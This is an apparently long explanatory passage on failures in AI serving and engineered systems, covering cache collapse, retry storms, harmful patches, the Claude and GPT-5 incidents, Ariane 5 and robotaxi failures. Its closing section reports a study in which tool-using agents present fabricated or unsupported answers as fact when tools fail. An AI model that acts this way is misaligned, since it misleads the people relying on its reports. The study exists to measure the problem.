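To test this explanation, the researchers used a different surge, of short sessions arriving at four times the normal rate for ten minutes. When it ended, about 110 sessions were active, 65 of them from the surge. In one run the researchers ended those 65 at once, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In another they let the 65 finish, which took up to 25 minutes. By then ordinary sessions had piled up too, and they kept accumulating after the last surge session ended. An hour and a half into the run, there were 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions as in a run without the surge.

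Lu and colleagues describe the balance with the equation

d*N*/d*t* = *λ* − *D*(*N*),

where *N* is the number of active sessions, *λ* is the rate at which new ones arrive and *D*(*N*) is the rate at which sessions finish. At first *D* rises with *N*, because more sessions are making progress. Once the cache overflows it falls. A moderate arrival rate therefore equals *D* at two values of *N*. If a surge pushes *N* past the higher value, sessions finish more slowly than they arrive and *N* keeps growing. Otherwise it returns to the lower value, where the server is healthy.

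The server recovers only if the arrival rate falls below the value of *D* in its collapsed state, which may be very low. In simulations of a larger server without extra cache, the researchers started at 50% of the maximum load, which the server handled comfortably, and quadrupled it for ten minutes. The server then recovered in every run if arrivals fell to 10% of the maximum, but in none if they fell only to 20%.

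A quadrupling is a severe test, and even the doubling in the main experiment exceeds the surges Lu and colleagues found in two records of real traffic, where the busiest ten minutes were 16% to 49% above the hourly average. But in the simulations, a surge of 25% to 50% was enough when the server was already close to its limit. A bigger cache let the server withstand higher loads but did not remove the danger.

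### Refusing new sessions or pausing old ones

Lu and colleagues propose BASIN, which limits how many sessions can compete for the cache. It predicts how large each new session will become and admits it only if there is room. It gives some preference to smaller sessions, without letting later arrivals overtake a large one indefinitely. It also lets the cache use idle memory from the processors that generate replies, and it turns sessions away if too many keep arriving. On real hardware, a simpler version that ordered sessions by arrival time produced 1.2 to 1.7 times as much useful output as the best existing method. The researchers tested the size-predicting version only in simulation.

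BASIN lets admitted sessions run to completion, which Huang and Liu's results suggest is a weakness once a server has collapsed. They studied the same failure with a different model and serving program, using pairs of tests in which the same sessions arrived at the same times. One run in each pair also received a five-minute burst of extra sessions. In nine of 12 pairs, only the run with the burst became permanently slow. In two pairs both runs did, and in one neither did. When the researchers switched off the prefix cache and adjusted the load to match the lower capacity, the backlog shrank after the burst, so the lasting failure depends on the cache.

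A healthy server in this study could complete about 0.05 sessions a second. When the server had to recompute nearly every turn, each session took about 78 seconds of its time, which reduced its capacity to about 0.013 sessions a second. Huang and Liu checked this by lowering the arrival rate after a collapse. The remaining work shrank when sessions arrived at 0.006 a second, stayed about level at 0.010 and grew at 0.014. Even at the lowest rate, the cache did not recover within two hours, so waiting for a quiet period may be a poor plan.

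They then compared ways to rescue a collapsed server:

| Control | Collapsed runs that recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – |
| Limit on new sessions only | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Limit adjusted by response time, with pausing | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Fixed limit on sessions, with pausing | 7 of 7 | at most 6 minutes |
| Limit on total conversation length, with pausing | 7 of 7 | under 5 minutes |

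A limit on new sessions leaves all the old ones competing for the cache. Pausing some of them between turns lets the others reuse their cached text again, finish and make room. A paused session loses no work, though the server usually has to reprocess its conversation once when it returns. The benefit of pausing is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that service returned quickly when they ended the surplus sessions. When they switched BASIN on in a simulated server that had already collapsed, bringing the backlog down to 60 sessions took 103 to 128 minutes. That measures something different from the recovery times in the table, which concern the cache, but it also suggests that limiting admission is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

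Huang and Liu's last method counts the tokens in all active conversations. It admits sessions until they would fill 75% of the cache and pauses some if they exceed 95%. A fixed limit on the number of sessions worked equally well when the sessions were alike. When long conversations followed short ones, fixed limits that suited the short ones let the server collapse, and limits strict enough for the long ones made customers wait needlessly during the earlier period. The retailer would face this choice if it used one server for brief warranty questions during the day and long report-writing jobs at night.

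Pausing causes delays. Sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after the rescue began took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed. With a larger model, pausing restored the cache, but the queue continued to grow because slightly more work arrived than even a healthy server could complete.

### Why cancelling abandoned calls isn't enough

An obvious way to stop a retry storm is to cancel a call as soon as its client gives up. Zhang and Wang tested this on one graphics processor running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with prompts of about 12,000 tokens. Clients waited 120 seconds for each attempt and retried up to three times. The call rate started at 0.6 times the server's capacity, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 0.6 times capacity for 12 minutes.

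Without retries, the server recovered within nine minutes of the surge. With retries and no cancellation, the four attempts per call raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity, and clients received no answers to calls that arrived in those 12 minutes. Cancelling abandoned attempts raised the share of calls answered to only 13–15%, and service still did not recover. Two other models showed the same pattern, with 28–38% of calls answered.

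During the overload, the queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its client gave up. The server started processing the prompt, then discarded the work when the client left, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Of the prompt tokens the server processed, 79% to 85% went to work it later abandoned. The clients waited a random 0.25 to 3 seconds before each retry, which shows that a short random delay can spread out retries without reducing their number enough.

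Other controls restored service. A retry budget caps retries as a share of first attempts. Zhang and Wang set it at 10%, which would limit the 80 requests a second in the earlier example to 88 attempts. They also tried coalescing. If the server is still working on the original call, a proxy attaches the retry to that call, so the retry creates no new work. The table shows what happened to the calls that arrived during the surge.

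| Control | Did service recover? | Surge calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| At most 100 calls in the server | Yes | 41% |
| At most 100 calls, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100% |

The retry budget protected later customers but did little for those caught in the surge. Coalescing answered everyone, but nearly half of the surge's calls got their answers after the original 120 seconds. A late answer is usually better than none for an agent that can't continue without one, but it doesn't help a customer who has already left the retailer's website.

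When the backlog is long, the clients waiting on the oldest calls are about to leave, so it makes sense to serve the newest calls first. Service did not recover under the usual order, even with the same limit and cancellation.

Coalescing also failed when the researchers combined it with immediate cancellation, because when a retry arrived, no running call was left for it to join. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved the problem.

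These results come from one version of one program, with artificial prompts and a single retry policy. The collapse also required a backlog about as long as the clients' timeout. After a surge of only 1.5 times capacity, which left a backlog of about 54 seconds of work, all three models recovered despite the retries.

### When to turn work away

Retry budgets and admission limits control how work enters a system, but they can't stop the backlog from growing if work keeps arriving faster than the system can complete it at its peak rate. The operator then has to add capacity or shed load, which means refusing some of the work. BASIN sheds sessions only when the long-run arrival rate exceeds the server's peak rate and the session at the head of the queue has waited 15 minutes. In a simulated hour of overload, limiting admission and turning away 82 sessions produced 25% more useful output than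 admitting every session.

The decision is easier if tasks are ranked by importance. The retailer could postpone its review-sorting job and conversation summaries before it refuses any customers. Refusing a request should also take little compute, because a server that reads a 12,000-token prompt before rejecting it has already done much of the work of answering it.

Operators need to see the trouble early, but the usual measurements can mislead them. Before the surge in Lu and colleagues' experiment, processor use, queue length and memory all indicated spare capacity. In Huang and Liu's collapsed servers, the processors stayed busy, which operators could mistake for healthy demand. Zhang and Wang found that when clients retried and cancelled, the server's count of processed prompt tokens missed a third to a half of the work, because the server recorded a prompt only after the first word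 of the reply. Huang and Liu recommend watching the share of prompt text found in the cache and comparing the number of active sessions with the number the cache can hold.

Even checking that a system is working can add to its load. Pandey and Singh describe a bug report about a gateway that relays calls to several model providers. Its health check queried a database and blocked every other request until the query finished. Health checks often run every ten seconds, and at that rate the gateway would briefly stop serving customers six times a minute.

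## What does patching one component do to the rest?

Whoever added that health check presumably wanted to make the gateway more reliable. A patch can do what its author intended and still harm the system, because other components depend on the behaviour it changes. In ordinary software, specifications limit this problem. A programmer can rewrite a date calculator without changing anything else, as long as it still returns the right dates. A learned component has no complete specification, so other components come to depend on whatever it happens to do.

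### Changing anything changes everything

Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that learned systems easily build up technical debt, the future cost of shortcuts taken to build software quickly. They attribute this to the way a model mixes all its inputs together, so that changing one input may change the best weights for all the others. Changes to training settings, the choice of data and almost anything else can have similar effects, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

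An engineer who changes a component can't always see what depends on it. Suppose the retailer's query router writes its labels to a log, and the spare-parts team uses the log to decide how many pumps to order. The router's engineers don't know this. When they split the label "warranty" into "warranty" and "extended cover", fewer questions are labelled "warranty", so the team orders fewer pumps. Sculley and colleagues call the spare-parts team an undeclared consumer.

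Glue code, which carries data into and out of a general-purpose package, also causes trouble. It can make up 95% of a mature system, and it tends to tie the system to one package's peculiarities. If the retailer's old language model opened every reply with a greeting, someone may have written a line of code that deletes the first sentence. That line would delete the answer if a new model gave it in the first sentence.

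Patches can also pile up. A team that needs a slightly different model may train a small second model to correct the first one's output, then a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can end in deadlock, where improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They give no measurements of how often this happens.

### When a better component makes a worse system

Suppose the retailer's reranker scores every passage 20 points too high. The next component, a filter, drops passages that score below 70, the cutoff that worked best of the several its engineers tried. In a test of 100 questions, the passage with the answer deserves a score of at least 70 for 60 questions, 50 to 69 for another 30, and less than 50 for the other 10. Because the scores are inflated, the filter keeps the right passage for 90 questions. After another engineer corrects the reranker, with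 the cutoff still at 70, the filter keeps the right passage for only 60.

Lowering the cutoff to 50 would solve this, if someone knew to do it. But adapting the downstream component doesn't always help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better on its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model.

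Researchers found that improving one model made others worse in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, how far it shifts between the images, which gives its distance. Other models use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A new training objective reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, the main car detector's score (average precision, where higher is better) fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and a second car detector's score fell from 33.6 to 32.8.

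The new model was better at points within 20 metres but worse at points further away, where most of the cars were, and the average did not show this difference. A one-point drop in score on a single data set might be partly due to chance, but it appeared with both detectors and under two scoring methods. Better distance estimates can help, since the main detector scored 68.1 when the researchers gave it the true distances.

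The pedestrian detectors failed for another reason. The researchers tested them only on people within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved, yet one detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6. It had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and the noise seems to have distorted what it learned about how pedestrians look. When the researchers trained it only on nearby people, the new estimates raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

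Upgrading one component can also make the whole system worse if its errors then overlap more with another component's. Suppose the retailer has two checkers, and a bad reply reaches the customer only if both miss it. Out of 100 bad replies, the first checker misses 30 and the second misses 20, but only two get past both. The retailer then upgrades the first checker to the model that the second one uses. The first checker now misses only 20, but they are the same 20 that the second misses, so 20 bad replies reach the customer instead of two. Retraining a later component can't undo this, because the two checkers' verdicts are now always identical. Wu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a pair of classifiers.

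### Patches around the core and inside it

Most patches to an AI assistant are instructions, filters or routing rules added around the core. An engineer can read such a patch, apply it to only some calls, and remove it. It can still have wide effects if many calls include the same instructions.

Other patches change or add to the core's weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Engineers can also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and train only those. Model editing changes selected weights to replace one stored fact, such as the length of a warranty. The retailer's router, reranker and reply writer all share one set of weights, so a change meant to improve the replies also changes how the assistant sorts questions and ranks passages.

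Two adapters can interfere if engineers merge them into the same weights. In one layer of a network, with original weights *W*, adapters *A* and *B*, and input *x*, the output before any further processing is

(*W* + *A* + *B*)*x* = *Wx* + *Ax* + *Bx*.

If *A* was trained on warranty questions and *B* on delivery questions, then *Bx* is an unplanned disturbance whenever *x* comes from a warranty question. Suppose the original model scores a wrong answer to a warranty question 1 point above the right one, and *A* adds 2 points to the right answer, which then leads by 1. If *B* subtracts 1.5 points from the right answer, the wrong one leads again, even though each adapter passed its own test.

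Repeated edits to facts carry a similar risk. If each edit independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling a particular unrelated answer, that answer would have about a 37% chance of still being intact after 1,000 edits. These numbers are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real ones by asking about facts that nobody meant to change.

A model's average score is a poor guide to this kind of damage. A model that answers 880 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 900 afterwards may have gained 20 correct answers and lost none, or gained 70 and lost 50. In the second case, 50 answers that customers could rely on before the update are now wrong, and the retailer has to compare the two versions question by question to find them.

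Patches that are safe separately can be harmful together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) studied systems that detect faked medical images and keep revising themselves while in use. In one run, a system adopted seven changes in a single round, each safe individually. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, although it had previously been better at recognising fakes, and it did not recover in the next ten rounds. Seven changes have 21 pairs and 128 possible combinations, so testing each change separately leaves nearly all the combinations untested.

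### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the models.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version with a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The router also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so a user whose first message was misrouted was likely to have later ones misrouted too.

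A wrong setting on some servers caused the second fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third came from removing an old patch. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks from the most probable ones. In December 2024 engineers found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote this code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which made a fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results.

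Anthropic's tests didn't show the problems users were reporting. The company explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test of final answers may miss it. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers were still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September.

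Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, in a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His objection is reasonable, since a test can compare the fast method's list of tokens with an exact one. But the bug appeared or disappeared depending on the number of requests in a batch, the neighbouring operations and even whether debugging tools were on, so a simple unit test could easily have missed it too.

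### The router at the launch of GPT-5

OpenAI had a simpler failure in the same month. GPT-5 depended on a router to choose between its fast and slow models. The day after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman said that the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The models themselves were working properly. Users still received fluent answers, so this was silent degradation, and they blamed GPT-5 because they couldn't see which model had replied. Altman did not explain the technical cause or why testing had missed it. OpenAI adjusted the router's rule for choosing a model and promised to show users which model was answering. It also agreed to let paying users go back to the older GPT-4o, a partial reversal that was possible only because OpenAI could still run that model.

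### Three more changes in spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published a second post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its coding agent. This time all three causes were deliberate changes to the software around the model.

On 4 March engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. Tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which the company accepted, but users objected to it.

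On 26 March Anthropic introduced a patch to save computation when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The patch was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing cached text, so the patch increased the computation it was meant to reduce. Anthropic believes the loss of caching is why some customers ran through their usage limits so fast.

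The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When engineers later removed the instructions one line at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

The session bug got past human and automated reviewers, unit tests, tests of the whole program and employees' use of the program. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests simulate, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Users' complaints prompted this investigation, as they had in 2025.

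| Change | Days until first fix or reversal | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests (2025) | 30 | Affected under 1% of requests at first |
| Wrong server setting (2025) | 8 | Evaluations not sensitive enough |
| Removed workaround (2025) | 9 | Bug came and went with unrelated conditions |
| Less reasoning by default (2026) | 34 | Anthropic accepted a known loss |
| Deleted reasoning (2026) | 15 | Appeared only after an idle hour |
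| Shorter replies (2026) | 4 | Evaluations too narrow |

### The outages of November 2026

Within a few days in mid-November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, US aviation authorities stopped flights nationwide, and customers of several large banks had trouble accessing their money. The failed systems were mostly ordinary software, but AI was relevant because it had made security flaws much easier to find. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier.

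Attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, so companies rush to patch them. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security explains that emergency patches often skip some testing and change components that everything else depends on. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said fear of attack forced the company to release fixes at once, without the tests it used to run.

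It is less clear how many of the outages came from rushed patches. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that most explanations pointed to software patching. For the banks and the National Security Agency, the evidence is second-hand, consisting of unnamed people's accounts of private talks with Congress and a statement to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, by a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner. JPMorgan Chase itself blamed an internal software bug. The flight stoppage began with a newly installed router at a radar facility in Arkansas, and Barmann notes that nobody could yet say whether the cause was a faulty device, tampering or a mistake.

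Microsoft's post-incident report (2026) gives the fullest published explanation of the outage and attributes it to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to the company's email service. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) dates the defect to a July update, four months before the outage. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced the servers' capacity by 14%, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto them, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but under the extra load the defect made servers stop responding. The system moved their traffic to the remaining servers, and the failure cascaded. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that newer servers were more vulnerable than the ones in the test labs, so testing had understated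 the danger.

The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. Several experts doubted it. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and were cascading failures of a kind engineers have known for decades, unrelated to AI-written code. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, warned that people tend to see conspiracies in coincidences. The outage tracker Downdetector received more reports that week than in any other week of the past year, but it counted three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the usual five.

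Fong-Jones's view is compatible with the rushed-patch theory, because AI can find a flaw that a person then fixes badly. The public evidence makes rushed patching plausible for the banks and the NSA, but it doesn't support blaming AI-written code. Microsoft's defect had been in place too long for a rush in November to explain it.

Delaying every patch would be dangerous too. Deciding which flaws are urgent can reduce the rush. The Straits Times quotes a count of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. But it is hard to know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

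### Pinned versions

An operator pins a component by fixing its version, so that it changes only when the operator chooses. Sculley and colleagues recommend this for data that comes from another team's model. But a pinned component goes out of date, and someone has to maintain the old version alongside the new one.

Pinning protects against some of these faults but not others. The spring 2026 changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface through which developers call the model directly. A company that had built its own software around the model kept its old prompts and settings and noticed nothing. The 2025 faults were in the servers, so a customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 would still have received bad answers from the same weights.

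The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted varied widely by platform. It was at most 0.18% on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, compared with 16% overall in Anthropic's worst hour.

### Testing the whole system

The filter with the cutoff of 70 would have failed a test that ran questions through the entire assistant, while a test of the reranker alone would have shown an improvement. An operator should therefore test the whole system after every change to a part. The test also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator needs approximately

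*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

judged replies from each version. For a fall from 90% to 87%, that is about 1,800. A test with 200 questions per version would detect it only about 15% of the time.

The formula helps explain why Anthropic's routing error stayed hidden for so long. Suppose that 90% of requests normally succeed and that every misrouted one fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the success rate falls to 89.3%, and detecting this drop takes about 28,000 judged requests per version. If 16% are misrouted, it takes about 100 per version. Sorting the results by server would have exposed the error much sooner, because in this example every misrouted request fails, compared with one in ten of the rest. Asking both versions the same questions also reduces the number of requests needed and shows which answers the update made worse.

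Reviewers can catch some faults before any test runs. Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the change that had caused the session bug, along with the related code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but missed it on the older Opus 4.6. This result covers only one bug, tested after the fact, and doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

### Staged release and reversal

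In a staged release, a new version goes first to a small share of users, and the operator widens the release only if those users have no more trouble than everyone else. This limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. If the retailer gives a bad prompt to 5% of its customers for a day, the other 95% never see it. Anthropic now plans gradual releases, with a waiting period, for any change that might make Claude less capable.

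The wait before completing a release has to be longer than the fault takes to appear. In OpenAI's outage of December 2024, stored addresses hid the problem for up to 20 minutes while the rollout continued. The session bug appeared only after an idle hour. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months, until maintenance, extra Teams traffic and peak demand coincided. Few operators could wait that long, so faults of that kind call for tests under reduced capacity and heavy load, on the same hardware customers use.

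Overlapping staged releases can make a fault harder to trace. Anthropic's three changes in 2026 reached different users on different schedules, and together they looked like a vague general decline. An operator who releases one change at a time, or at least records which users have which changes, can compare users with and without each change. This is hard to do when there are 1,400 security fixes in a month.

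When a release goes wrong, the quickest remedy is usually to restore the previous version, even before anyone understands the fault. Anthropic reversed the change to Sonnet 4's token selection as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug in that model. But reversing a security patch reopens the vulnerability, and reversing a change to a component can break anything that has since adapted to that change. The retailer's engineers could restore last week's prompt in a minute, but they would still have to find the notes that the assistant saved to customers' records while the bad prompt was in use.

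## What should a component do when it fails?

Testing and staged releases keep many faults from reaching customers, but some get through, and the damage depends partly on how the faulty component behaves. Suppose the retailer's order lookup can't reach its database while the assistant is answering the washing machine question. The lookup could respond in six ways, each of which requires something from the components around it.

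| Response | What the order lookup does | What the other components need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Shuts down | A way to notice, and a spare or a way to manage without it |
| Stay silent | Keeps running but returns nothing | A time limit on every call |
| Report the error | Returns a message that the database is unreachable | A way to recognise the message and choose a next step |
| Return a marked fallback | Returns last night's copy of the order, with its date | A rule for when old data will do |
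| Continue in degraded mode | Looks up this month's orders, which it stores separately, but no older ones | Knowledge of which functions remain |
| Move the system to a safe state | Triggers a halt to all bookings and charges and a handover to a person | The ability to halt at any point, and a person who is free |

A component that has stopped can't send wrong data, so stopping is a good choice if a spare can take over. But a caller that gets no reply can't tell whether the component has stopped or is just slow. If the caller waits too little time before retrying, it will repeat calls that would have succeeded and add to the load.

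Stopping is dangerous when the system needs the component's output continuously, or when the component protects something. If the filter that checks the retailer's replies crashes, the orchestrator can send replies unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or send none, which they call failing closed. Some systems also can't reach a safe state immediately. An aeroplane, for example, has to keep flying until it lands. The retailer's assistant can safely hand customers to a person only while enough people are on duty.

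### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too large for the space reserved for it.

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, with identical hardware and software, to measure its orientation and movement. One supplied data to the main computer while the other ran alongside it as a spare. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the spare tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion raised an exception, a signal that an operation can't be completed, and no code handled it. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure to the rest of the system, storing the details and shutting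 down its processor. The spare shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

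The unhandled conversion was in a function that aligned the units before launch and was no longer useful in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, had needed it to restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an exception but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80% and partly because they believed the other three would stay well within limits. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. A ground test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault, but the units' specification didn't include that trajectory, and nobody ran the test. The Board recommended running only the functions needed in flight and confining exceptions to the task in which they occur. Following the second recommendation, if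 the retailer's assistant fails to summarise an old conversation, it should abandon the summary and still answer the customer.

Both units shut down because their designers had assumed that any fault would be a random hardware fault. Shutting down is sensible in that case, because the spare probably still works. But a design error affects identical units together, and here it shut down two units that the Board describes as still healthy. Neither could restart, because a unit can't easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in mid-flight. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. That would probably have saved this rocket, since the number that overflowed had no use after lift-off.

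An error report is dangerous if the receiver can mistake it for a result, as the misread diagnostics on Ariane 5 show. A clearer report would have prevented the rocket's violent turn, but it would not have saved the mission, which the Board considered lost once both units were off. On a system with another source of data, it might have prevented the loss too. None of the Board's 14 recommendations explicitly requires diagnostics to look different from data.

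The second and third lessons have to be applied together. If a sensor really is faulty, its best available data may be wrong, and a receiver can allow for this only if the sensor marks the data as doubtful.

### When a driverless car should stop

Two incidents in San Francisco show why engineers can't rely on any single manoeuvre when a car fails. That includes stopping, which seems to be an obvious safe state for a car, though not for a rocket.

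On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reported that the Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet, and that she suffered severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle but classified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind the second movement. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about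 its own position.

Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, so the main fault was the car's wrong diagnosis, which it used to choose a safe state. Staying still would have been safer because it required fewer assumptions about what had happened. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company explained in the recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that after some collisions the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

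Cruise's own error report was also incomplete. Fortune found that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after the impact but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included that the company had not disclosed the car's second movement at a meeting the morning after the collision.

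Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. They stayed still when they should have moved. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. That evening Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and then returned them to their depots in waves. Mission Local (2025) reported that they were back on the roads by the next afternoon.

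Asking for help is sensible for one uncertain car, but all the cars share a limited capacity to answer. If a company can answer ten requests a minute and 500 cars ask within ten minutes, 400 will still be waiting when the ten minutes are up, and the last will wait another 40 minutes. Waymo designed the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but the cars will also make more of these decisions without a check.

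A driverless car that can only stop may not satisfy the authorities. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if they are already inside.

### The freeway suspension of November 2026

In the third case, the cars apparently detected nothing wrong. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break.

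After 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May, Waymo kept its robotaxis off highways until it could update their software (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the software prioritised avoiding other hazards in some of those incidents and failed to recognise the construction zone in others. Even a well-designed safe state does not help when the software fails to recognise the zone, because nothing triggers it.

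Avoiding freeways is a degraded mode for a whole fleet, and it is fairly painless because most trips can use slower roads. After the ban, Waymo extended the suspension in November to every area where it offered freeway rides, five in all according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after*, and kept operating on ordinary streets. Deciding when to leave a degraded mode is harder. Waymo had taken corrective steps after the spring incidents and returned to the freeways, but its cars drove into construction zones again. The DMV now won't lift the restriction until the company shows that its corrections work.

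### Agents that hide an error

A language-model agent can respond to a fault by inventing a result, which none of the six options covers. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measures how often this happens. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers made a tool fail in one of nine ways. The agents could still finish each task another way. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents' success rates ranged from 19% to 68%, and 6% to 26% of their runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact.

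| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The 38% for partial data is probably an underestimate, because the fault didn't alter the output in more than a quarter of the runs where it fired. DeepSeek-V4 was the most reliable of the four models overall, but it still gave a false answer in 27% of runs with partial data.

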